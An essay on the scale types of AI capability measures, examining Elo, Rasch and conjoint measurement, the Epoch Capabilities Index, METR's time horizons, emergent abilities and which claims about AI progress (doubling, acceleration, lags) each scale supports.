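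When the rule does hold, strengths and ratings contain the same information but give different gaps between players. Players with strengths of 1, 2 and 4 are 1 and 2 apart in strength, but 120 rating points separate each from the next. Game results give no reason to prefer either scale. A commenter on *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* applies this to progress, noting that steady gains in Elo are the same as exponential gains in strength.

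The ratios also depend on the kind of contest. If the players with odds of 2 to 1 and 3 to 1 switch from single games to best-of-three matches, the odds become 2.9 to 1 and 5.4 to 1. A's strength is now 2.9 times B's instead of twice, even though nobody has improved. The ratio between the two rating gaps changes only from 1.58 to 1.61, so here the ratios of intervals are much more stable than the ratios of strengths.

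None of this shows how good a winner is at anything other than winning. In Lewis's example, one model beats another on Codeforces 99.9% of the time. Its strength as a contestant is about a thousand times the other's, but it isn't necessarily a thousand times better at programming.

### The Rasch model and conjoint measurement

A test question can take the place of an opponent. In the *Rasch model*, the simpler parent of the many-facet model for judges, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with log-odds

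log [*P*/(1 − *P*)] = θ − δ.

The Rasch model has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with strengths *e*^θ for the AI model and *e*^δ for the question. If two AI models answer equally difficult questions and get half and a third of them right, their odds of success are 1 to 1 and 1 to 2, so the first has twice the strength of the second. The difference between their log-odds is the same on every question, so ability can be measured in units of log-odds.

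The equation assumes that ability and difficulty combine by subtraction, an assumption that needs justification. On the British Association's committee, the physicist Norman Campbell had objected that nobody can join two sensations end to end like rods. In 1964, Luce and the statistician John Tukey answered this objection with *additive conjoint measurement*, a theory that needs only the order of the results that two factors produce together.

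One condition, *independence*, requires models to rank in the same order on every set of questions, and the sets to rank in the same order of difficulty for every model. These invented success rates satisfy independence but not the other main condition, *double cancellation*, which is less obvious.

| Model | Hard questions | Medium questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 45% | 60% |
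| B | 40% | 55% | 75% |
| C | 65% | 70% | 85% |

Model A does better on medium questions (45%) than B does on hard ones (40%). Moving from hard to medium questions must therefore be worth more than B's advantage over A. Similarly, B does better on easy questions (75%) than C on medium ones (70%), so moving from medium to easy must be worth more than C's advantage over B. Adding these together, moving from hard to easy should be worth more than C's whole advantage over A. But C's 65% on hard questions beats A's 60% on easy ones. In symbols, the first two comparisons require

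θ_A − δ_medium > θ_B − δ_hard and θ_B − δ_easy > θ_C − δ_medium,

and their sum is θ_A − δ_easy > θ_C − δ_hard, which the scores contradict. No abilities and difficulties can reproduce this table by subtraction, whatever increasing curve we use as the link.

If C had scored 58% on the hard questions, the table would pass. Abilities of 0, 2 and 6 for the three models and difficulties of 8, 5 and 0 for the three sets would then put all nine scores in the right order. So would abilities of 0, 4 and 9.5 with difficulties of 12, 7 and 0. The exact gaps between the models are therefore not determined, but the gap between B and C must be larger than the gap between A and B. C's 58% on hard questions is higher than B's 55% on medium ones, so the ability gap between B and C is larger than the difficulty gap between the hard and medium sets. That difficulty gap is in turn larger than the ability gap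 between A and B.

This result depends only on the order of the nine scores, so squaring them all, or applying any other increasing transformation to all of them, would not change it. Comparing more models on more sets of questions narrows the range of possible gaps further. If the data also meet two conditions that guarantee a fine enough supply of models and questions, the abilities are unique up to *x* → *ax* + *b*, which makes them an interval scale.

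Passing the test on a small table is weak evidence, though, because 36 of the 42 orderings of nine different scores that satisfy independence also satisfy double cancellation. Failing can also be weak evidence. With 100 questions per set, the difference between 60% and 65% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the contradiction in the table could easily be due to chance.

### Michell's objection

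The psychologist Joel Michell has argued for decades that psychometricians, who design and analyse mental tests, assume that abilities are quantities without testing whether they are. An ability is a quantity only if differences in it have definite ratios, which Michell considers an empirical question. People might differ in ability only by order, as minerals do in hardness on the scratch test. Psychometricians typically fit a model that already assumes ability is a number on a line, then report the resulting numbers as measurements.

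One reply is that the Rasch model already has the right structure, because its probabilities depend only on θ − δ and therefore, if correct, satisfy every condition of conjoint measurement. But the fitted probabilities always satisfy these conditions, so a real test has to use the observed success rates, which contain noise. Critics such as Andrew Kyngdon therefore deny that fitting a Rasch model amounts to conjoint measurement.

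The few studies that have tested these conditions have given mixed results. In 1979, Perline, Wright and Wainer found considerable violations in a questionnaire about parole but not in intelligence tests taken by Danish troops. In 2011, Kyngdon checked a reading test and found that the conditions held only after he rearranged the table in a way that contradicted the test's difficulty ratings. The objection is therefore a reason to test the conditions, but it doesn't show that ability is merely ordinal.

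Lewis reports a stranger form of the objection. Suppose the questions get better at separating models until each question has an exact threshold. Together they then form a perfect Guttman scale, which only ranks the models. It seems odd that improving the test would remove information about the distances between models, if the test ever had any.

Lewis answers that an exact threshold may not be an improvement. A question with an exact threshold shows only which side of it a model is on, while a 73% success rate also shows how far the model's ability exceeds the question's difficulty. This works only if the randomness comes from the match between ability and difficulty, not from unrelated noise. For AI models, developers can partly control the randomness. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 73% of the time and takes a majority vote of three independent answers, its success rate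 rises to 82%, and its lead over the question's difficulty grows from 1 unit to 1.5. Whether that counts as more ability or just more computing time depends on how ability is defined.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known scale of this kind for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, published by the research group Epoch AI. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which treats each benchmark as a single question with a score between 0 and 1. Its central equation is

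score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*x*).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and σ is the logistic curve, which the Rasch model also uses. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score changes around that point.

The original study fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Overlaps between the benchmarks connect models that never took the same test. Two changes leave every predicted score as it was:

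- adding the same number to every *C* and *D*, because only *C* − *D* matters;
- dividing every *C* and *D* by a positive number *k* and multiplying every α by *k*, because α(*C* − *D*) stays the same.

These are exactly the admissible transformations of an interval scale. The study fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now uses other constraints and converts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Ratios of scores are therefore meaningless. GPT-5 scores 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the current scale, but in the study it scored 46% higher than the June 2024 version of that model (2.65 against 1.81).

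Letting slopes differ between benchmarks departs from the Rasch model and has a drawback. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI is the harder benchmark for a model at 140 but the easier one for a model at 150. This reversal violates independence, so additive conjoint measurement can't justify the intervals here, at least in its simple form. In Lewis's terms, allowing a separate slope for each benchmark implies that the benchmarks measure ability in different units.

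### How the link function sets the intervals

When the slopes and difficulties are free to vary, only the shape of the curve can determine the intervals. Suppose one model improves from 50% to 73% on a benchmark and another improves from 88% to 95%. The table shows the size of each improvement under five links. The complementary log-log link is the curve 1 − exp(−exp(*x*)), the log-log link is its mirror image, and the clipped linear link is a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%.

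| Link function | Step from 50% to 73% | Step from 88% to 95% | First step ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-log | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| Logistic | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Normal curve | 0.61 | 0.47 | 1.3 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.64 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| Clipped linear | 0.23 | 0.07 | 3.3 |

The two improvements are practically equal under the logistic link, but the first is nearly twice as large as the second under the complementary log-log link and more than three times as large under the linear link. Both models improved under every link.

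(Lewis gives a similar example, in which going from 22% to 37% counts the same as going from 88% to 95%. The idea is right but the numbers are slightly off. On the logistic curve those steps are 0.73 and 0.95, and going from 22% to 42% would match.)

Suppose a model may try a question *k* times, independently, and needs only one success. On the complementary log-log scale, this adds log *k* to every model's score, so the question becomes easier by the same amount for all of them. On the logistic scale, ten attempts add 2.8 units for a model that starts at 10% and 6.9 units for one that starts at 50%, so the curves for one attempt and for ten attempts can't both be logistic. Tasks that require several successes in a row suit the log-log link, because the requirement shifts every model's score by the same amount on that scale. A varied set of benchmarks is therefore unlikely to share one curve.

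In principle, one can tell from scores which link is right. Lewis notes that chess officials switched from the normal curve to the logistic one because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. But the links differ most near 0% and 100%, where benchmark scores are least informative. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared the logistic link with the clipped linear one.

| Link | *R*² | Mean squared error | AIC | BIC |
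|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.8641 | 0.0098 | −6,490 | −5,178 |
| Clipped linear | 0.8683 | 0.0095 | −6,472 | −5,159 |

The straight line has a slightly higher *R*² and a slightly lower error, both of which are better. The logistic curve has lower AIC and BIC values, which are also better. These criteria reward a good fit and penalise extra parameters. Both versions have 253 parameters, so the difference between AIC and BIC is the same for each, and the second criterion adds no further evidence for the logistic curve. The study concludes that the links perform similarly well in cross-validation, which tests predictions of scores left out of the fit.

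Lewis calls the two links indistinguishable on these data, which is fair for prediction but leaves out the 18-point difference in AIC. Statisticians would usually count a difference that large as clear support for the logistic curve if the rest of the model were right. Still, the two links predict benchmark scores almost equally well, even though the relative size of a pair of steps differs between them by a factor of three.

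Changing the link affects the whole index less than a single benchmark, because each model's capability is estimated from several scores and the slopes adjust to the new curve. Lewis grants that another link would mostly change fine details, such as the gap between two neighbouring releases. He replaces each ECI score with its rank and finds that the ranks correlate with the original scores at about 0.97. This shows that the overall pattern is stable, but a high correlation is little evidence about the size of the gaps.

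### The gaps between GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5

A fit that included older models gave estimated capabilities of 1.01 for GPT-3 (text-davinci-001), 1.62 for GPT-4 and 2.61 for GPT-5. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 0.99, about 1.6 times the gap of 0.61 between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The study describes the later gap as possibly twice as large as the earlier one, and Lewis repeats that the earlier gap was about half the later one, but both descriptions overstate the difference.

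The result surprised people, many of whom had found GPT-5 the less impressive advance. The study suggests two explanations. OpenAI released more models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which may have made the total improvement less noticeable, and the estimates for early models are based on few scores. Lewis offers a third explanation, that the intervals come from the modelling assumptions and so need not match people's sense of improvement.

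All three could be true. The ratio of 1.6 doesn't depend on the anchors, so it is meaningful if the logistic model is right. But neither the surprise nor the fit is enough to establish whether the model is right, and people's impressions are poor evidence about the ratio of two gaps.

Epoch AI says that a single ECI value means nothing by itself, but that comparisons between models are meaningful. It also describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, though other things people care about need not be linear in ECI. Epoch AI treats a change in the index's slope over time as a change in the speed of progress, which also assumes that equal intervals mean the same thing across the scale.

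Part of this defence follows from how the scale is built. A 10-point rise in ECI multiplies a model's expected odds on WeirdML by about 2.2, and on ARC-AGI by about 8, wherever the model starts. Anyone can check this against benchmark scores, and Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an ECI value back into expected scores on each benchmark. Nothing in the fit supports the further claim that equal rises are equally impressive.

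Epoch AI's latest version also reports a range of plausible values for each model, and it includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. These precautions deal with noise and with scores too close to the floor or ceiling to be useful. The ranges are still calculated using the logistic curve, so they don't include uncertainty about the curve's shape.

### When one number is not enough

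All these scales describe each model's capability with a single number, which the Rosetta Stone study describes as a simplification. Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. When a model's skills are uneven, its estimated capability depends on which benchmarks the collection contains. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence without adding any questions.

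It is also unclear what the single number represents. An index could have good intervals and still mostly measure model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) fitted latent-trait models to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard. In the standard version, the dominant trait appeared to be a proxy for the number of parameters in each language model. When Kearns explicitly let size influence capabilities, that trait disappeared, and the new capabilities predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than those from the existing method based on scaling laws.

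A single scale cannot represent both people and AI models. Most people do very well on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and score near chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, uses four skills instead: abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. This version predicted held-out scores much better than the single-number index.

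Only 6% of the combinations had scores, and repeated runs of the fit identified different sets of four skills. The runs identified the same skills only under two added assumptions: that experts are at least as good as average people on every skill, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four runs out of ten placed the human groups differently.

Adding skills to a statistical model creates more ways to describe the same predictions. Suppose each benchmark's expected score depends on a weighted sum of two skills. If the weights are unrestricted, we can replace the first skill with the sum of both and adjust the weights so that every prediction stays the same. An AI model with skills of 2 and 1 leads one with skills of 1 and 3 on the original first skill, but trails it 3 to 4 on the new one. Without further assumptions, therefore, even the order of AI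 models on a single skill is not meaningful. Requiring positive weights, as the four-skill index does, rules out many such changes but not necessarily all.

When the pool of questions changes over time, ability estimates from different periods aren't directly comparable unless someone links the old and new pools, according to *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab. The ECI links them by refitting all models and benchmarks together, so a model's score can change even when its own results haven't.

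### Leaving the curve free

We can also drop the assumption about the curve's shape. *Mokken scaling* requires only that the chance of success never falls as ability rises, and each question or benchmark may have its own curve. Let *f*(*C*) be the expected score on some benchmark and let *T* be any strictly increasing function. If we replace every capability *C* by *T*(*C*) and every curve *f* by *f*(*T*⁻¹), each predicted score stays the same. We therefore can't use the data to distinguish *C* from its cube or its exponential, so capability is ordinal.

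The table shows what each further assumption buys if we knew the exact expected scores of many models on many benchmarks.

| Assumption about the curves | What the scores would then determine |
|---|---|
| Each one rises with ability | the order of the models |
| They also never cross | one order of difficulty that holds for all models |
| They differ only by a shift, in some unknown shape | ability on an interval scale, and the shape itself |
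| They are logistic, with any slopes | ability on an interval scale, even from one benchmark |

The last row shows how much the claim of an interval scale depends on the logistic assumption. With only one benchmark, we could take the log-odds of each score and call the result an interval scale. The third row is more demanding but more convincing, because the data could prove it wrong.

A free curve also makes it harder to put different benchmarks on one scale. Suppose model A has a score only on the first benchmark, model B only on the second, and model M on both. If A scored above M and M scored above B, then A ranks above B, ignoring noise and assuming a single ability. If A and B both scored below M, their order remains unknown. The logistic model would still rank them by comparing how far each fell below M. The index has scores for only a fifth of the model-benchmark combinations, so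 many of its comparisons must depend on such distances.

Lewis sees a serious drawback in both approaches. Carefully selecting questions that fit the Rasch model gives a scale with equal units, but it measures the tendency to answer those questions correctly, not ability in general. Every question can be included if we make only Mokken's assumptions, but then the scale no longer has equal units. The ECI lies between these approaches and, in his view, has both problems. I would put less weight than he does on the lack of equal units when the gaps between scores are large.

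### Demand levels

The demand-level scales published in *Nature* in 2026 use a written rubric to rate a question's difficulty, whereas the methods so far infer it from the scores of the models that tried the question. The rubric describes what each level of an ability, such as reasoning or specialist knowledge, demands. A rater assigns the question a level, starting at 0 for no demand, and a model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Adding another AI model doesn't change the existing levels, which is an advantage over the ECI.

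A rubric by itself gives only ordered categories, just as a judge's grades do, even though level 0 has a fixed meaning.

Defining the levels by how few people can do a task could put them on a stronger type of scale. Suppose each step up divided the share of people who can do the task by the same factor, say 10. Everyone could do a task at level 0, one person in 100 a task at level 2, and one in 10,000 a task at level 4. Choosing a factor other than 10 would multiply every level by a constant, so the levels would lie on a ratio scale.

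However, they would be a ratio scale of rarity, and equal steps in rarity need not be equal steps in ability. For the same reason, it is not known whether the difference in ability between IQs of 100 and 115 is the same as between 115 and 130. The levels would also depend on the population. If more people learned algebra, algebra questions would drop to a lower level, and so would an AI model that could just about solve them, even though the questions and the model had stayed the same.

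## Trends, jumps and doublings in AI progress

The scale type of a score also limits what we can conclude from its curve over time. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 10 in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third. The table applies three increasing transformations to these scores.

| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | First gain | Second gain | Progress looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
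| *x* | 10 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 20 | faster |
| *x* + 30 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 10 | 20 | faster |
| log₂ *x* | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 1 | 1 | steady |
| −100/*x* | −10 | −5 | −2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | slower |

"Higher than last year" is true in every row, so it needs only order. "Speeding up" compares two gains. The transformation *x* → *ax* + *b* multiplies both gains by *a*, so the claim is meaningful on an interval scale, but logarithms and reciprocals can make it false. "Doubled" is true only in the top row and needs a ratio scale. (A weaker claim survives in the second row: the later gain is still twice the earlier one.)

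If the scores are only ordinal, some increasing transformation of them can turn any curve that always rises into a straight line, or make it bend either way. So we can say when the curve rises, falls or stays level, but nothing else about its shape.

### Sudden abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities* of language models, which smaller models lack and larger ones have. On some tasks, accuracy stayed near chance until models reached a certain size, then rose sharply.

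A change of scale can produce this pattern. If an answer is right only when all ten of its steps are right, and a model gets each step right independently with probability *p*, then it gets the answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on whole answers | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

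As accuracy per step rises from 0.50 to 0.90 in four equal increments, about 70% of the improvement in whole-answer accuracy comes in the last increment. The weakest model, with a per-step accuracy of 0.50, would most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions. When accuracy per step rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and then to 0.95, progress appears to slow if measured per step (gains of 0.10 and 0.05) but not if measured by whole answers (gains of 0.24 and 0.25).

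Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric can make abilities seem to appear suddenly. When they gave GPT-3 models arithmetic problems, accuracy jumped with model size, but the number of wrong symbols in the answers fell smoothly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

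Jason Wei replied that people who ask for a sum want the right sum, and an answer with one wrong digit is no use to them. This is a fair defence of measuring accuracy on whole answers. That accuracy is a proportion on an absolute scale, and a rise from 0.11 to 0.60 matters to anyone who needs fully correct answers. But the rise doesn't show that anything in the model changed suddenly.

Later work complicated both positions. In 2024, Du and colleagues plotted scores against the loss that models reached in training. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even under metrics that give partial credit. That year, Schaeffer and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice tests is hard to predict from a model's size, partly because it depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options.

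Du's result is harder to explain away, because no increasing transformation can turn a level stretch into a rise, and no continuous transformation can remove a true jump. However, developers train models at a limited number of sizes, so researchers cannot tell a jump from a steep rise between two sizes. Counting wrong symbols also does more than rescale accuracy, since it records partial progress that accuracy discards.

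### METR's time horizon

We need a ratio scale to say that AI progress is exponential, or that something doubles every few months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers one in units of human working time. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the *50% time horizon*, which is the time people typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time.

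METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt its software tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the typical number of attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR lacked valid times and used an expert's figure. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results:

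log [*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*,

where *P* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*. When *P* is 1/2 the left side is 0, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and therefore how far apart the horizons for different success rates are. With an invented slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them. A model that succeeds "half the time" can still succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

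GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. Lewis gives 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. In its January update, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole period, and every 130.8 days since 2023. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer.

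Minutes are on a ratio scale, so "Opus 4.6 has 2.45 times the horizon of Opus 4.5" is meaningful. The claim has to include the success rate, though, because by Lewis's figures the ratio is only about 1.4 for the 80% horizon. The claim is also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon, and its lower end is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5.

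Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But multiplying every horizon by the same factor is like changing the unit, so it doesn't change the doubling time. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

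The measured doubling times could be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, because the recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks. Suppose the recorded times are proportional to *t*^0.8, where *t* is the time a typical professional would need. Growth would still be exponential, but a recorded doubling time of 131 days would correspond to a true one of about 105 days. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

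### Whether capability doubled

Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says AI is getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. This claim about capability follows from the doubling of the horizon only if capability is proportional to the horizon.

Lewis argues that capability isn't a linear function of the time horizon. The horizon grew by 426 minutes from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, after reaching 293 minutes in the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one version update would be a bigger advance than everything before it. If the relationship were a straight line that didn't pass through zero, the update would still be about one and a half times as large as the advance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, which added 289 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, the update is only about a fifth as large as that earlier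 advance, at 1.3 doublings against 6.2.

The wide interval for Opus 4.6 weakens the example but not the argument, because whenever a quantity doubles steadily, the latest doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth. People accept this for the number of transistors on a chip, so Lewis is relying on a judgement that capability is different, and that no single update could add more than all the progress from the first computers to reasoning models. That judgement is plausible and counts against a straight line, but it doesn't determine which curve is right.

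Lewis also plots the share of METR's tasks that each model completed. This raw score rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the horizon, by about 6 percentage points per doubling. The same test results look like steady progress when plotted as raw scores and explosive progress when plotted as horizons. Most of this relationship comes from the choice of tasks. If task lengths are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the horizon brings the same number of new tasks within reach. At 6 points per doubling, going from 0% to 100% takes about 17 doublings, which is roughly the range from one second to 30 hours, the approximate length of METR's longest tasks.

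METR measured the task lengths separately from the models' success, so the exponential is not a mere convention. Lewis grants this, but explains the exponential by suggesting that the time a person needs for a task may grow exponentially as the task gets harder for them. A student who takes weeks over a problem that a specialist solves in an hour is not hundreds of times worse at mathematics. Research on response times supports this explanation, since the logarithms of people's completion times tend to follow a bell curve. If Lewis is right, the logarithm of the horizon is a better measure of ability than the horizon itself.

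Nguyen and Fithian tested how closely a task's difficulty for AI follows the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They estimated difficulty from the results of 26 AI models and fitted a flexible curve relating it to human time. The curve was close to a straight line in log time, except that it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their two statistical models predicted held-out results better than the straight line did on all 12 measures.

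This is the best evidence so far on the scale's spacing, but like the Epoch index, it depends on an assumed logistic link.

### The value of longer tasks

We can also defend task length as useful in its own right, without calling it "capability". Employers pay for work by the hour, so Lewis concedes that "can do twice as long tasks" is not a crazy stand-in for "twice as productive".

METR's time horizon doesn't measure an amount of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An office whose jobs take either ten minutes or ten hours would gain little when the horizon rises from one hour to two. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, with automatic scoring and no need to know a company's history. METR says an 8-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. According to Lewis, horizons rose from about one hour to about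 five during 2025 and 2026, while the effect measured in METR's studies of programmers went from a 20% slowdown to a speed-up of about 20%, with many caveats.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The doubling times would match only if these ratios stayed constant. Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated one. If so, neither the length of the horizon nor its growth rate carries over from METR's tasks to the companies' own work.

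### The acceleration of 2024

An exponential curve in minutes always gets steeper, so people who say that horizons accelerated mean that the doubling time got shorter. The 2025 study that introduced the horizon found that the doubling time may have fallen from 7 months to 4 during 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a similar break in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models gained 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. Comparing these rates requires an interval scale, so the result depends on the index's logistic curve.

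The two findings agree closely. The Rosetta Stone study estimates that a model of capability *C* has a time horizon of exp(3.69*C* − 4.58). Under this formula, the two rates of gain double the time horizon about every 6.4 and 3.3 months.

Each finding is fairly weak by itself. The Rosetta Stone paper tested its method on artificial data with no acceleration, and the method falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The break it found in the real data fell just short of its twofold threshold. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimates doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, which looks more like a gradual change than a sudden one.

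Lewis suggests that the two measures could share a flaw, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it would normally be. METR combined a set of very short software actions with a set of longer tasks. Progress appears to speed up when models reach a raw score of about 25%, which is roughly where the short actions end and the longer tasks begin. A longer task is like a chain of *n* short ones, so if a model succeeds at each with probability *p*, its success rate on the whole task is something like *p*ⁿ, and small improvements in *p* produce large improvements in the score. A steady rise in *p* could therefore make progress appear to speed up as the measurement moves from the short actions to the longer tasks.

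The index may have a similar problem where newer benchmarks join older ones. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, just as developers released models trained to reason at length. Lewis finds that these newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. If the new tests favour the new models' skills, the index will count some of that advantage as general capability. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a gentler slope, showed no acceleration.

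Lewis calls the case "far from conclusive", which seems right. Reasoning models were a real advance and would have produced much the same bend. The refit by Nguyen and Fithian also counts slightly against the bend being an artefact. Their estimates of ability allow for an uneven relation between time and difficulty, yet after rescaling they are almost identical to METR's original estimates, so the bend must still be there. But Nguyen and Fithian assume a single slope for all tasks, which is what Lewis questions. The natural test would be to measure progress on the longer tasks alone, before and after 2024, but it wouldn't settle much because the earlier models failed nearly all of them.

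In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported by Mowshowitz, 2026, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecasts in response in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR's estimate relies partly on the Epoch index, and "twice as fast" is a ratio of two slopes, so it too depends on the spacing of the index. METR also had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

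### What a ceiling hides

FrontierMath's Tier 4, a harder set of problems added after the first three tiers, shows how quickly a benchmark can stop being useful for measuring trends. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised tier in September 2026. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

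The next model can gain at most 2.4 points, however much better it is at mathematics. A chart of the best scores will therefore level off, and a reader could mistake this for a slowdown in progress. Converting the scores to log-odds stretches the top of the scale, but it doesn't recover the missing information about how much better the model is. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the size of the last gain before it would depend on one or two problems.

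A test can give misleading results before scores reach its maximum. Lewis reports that changing Opus 4.6's data so that it passes every short task it failed lowers its estimated 50% horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Doing better on easy tasks shouldn't make a model look less capable, but it does here because there are too few very long tasks to constrain the curve.

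METR has since added harder tasks. Its November update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include much longer ones and some that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. A floor hides differences between models just as a ceiling does, because a model that nearly produced a useful evaluation gets the same zero as one that came nowhere close. Longer tasks also won't necessarily extend the old scale evenly. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is could be unusually flat or steep beyond 30 hours.

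### Dates and lags

Some claims about progress don't require an interval scale because they are about time instead of scores. Let *s*(*t*) be the best score at time *t*, and consider the first date on which *s*(*t*) ≥ *c*. For any strictly increasing φ, φ(*s*(*t*)) ≥ φ(*c*) on the same dates, so applying φ to the scores and the threshold doesn't change the first date. The simplest example is the date on which a model first solves a given task.

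Lags work the same way. Here are invented dates on which two laboratories reached three scores.

| Score | Lab A | Lab B | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | January | July | 6 months |
| 50 | April | September | 5 months |
| 80 | October | January | 3 months |

Squaring the scores would change only the left-hand column. The lags are measured in months, a ratio scale, so it is meaningful to say that Lab B's lag halved. We can also compare the laboratories' speeds over the same range of scores. Lab B went from 30 to 80 in six months, and Lab A took nine. We can't tell whether Lab A sped up, because that would mean comparing the distance from 30 to 50 with the distance from 50 to 80.

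Lizka Vaintrob recommends using benchmarks to follow milestones, to see how far one kind of model is behind another, and to track how quickly the cost of a given level of performance falls. She notes that lags become less meaningful as a benchmark saturates, because all models end up scoring near the maximum. A laboratory that reaches 97% on Tier 4 next year may be much more or much less than a year behind in mathematics.

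The date of a first recorded solution also depends on who tests the models and how. A developer may keep a model private for months, which delays testing by outsiders. A team that allows a thousand attempts at a problem will probably record a solution earlier than one that allows a single attempt. Two first-solution dates are therefore comparable only if the testers used similar rules and tested models at similar stages of release.
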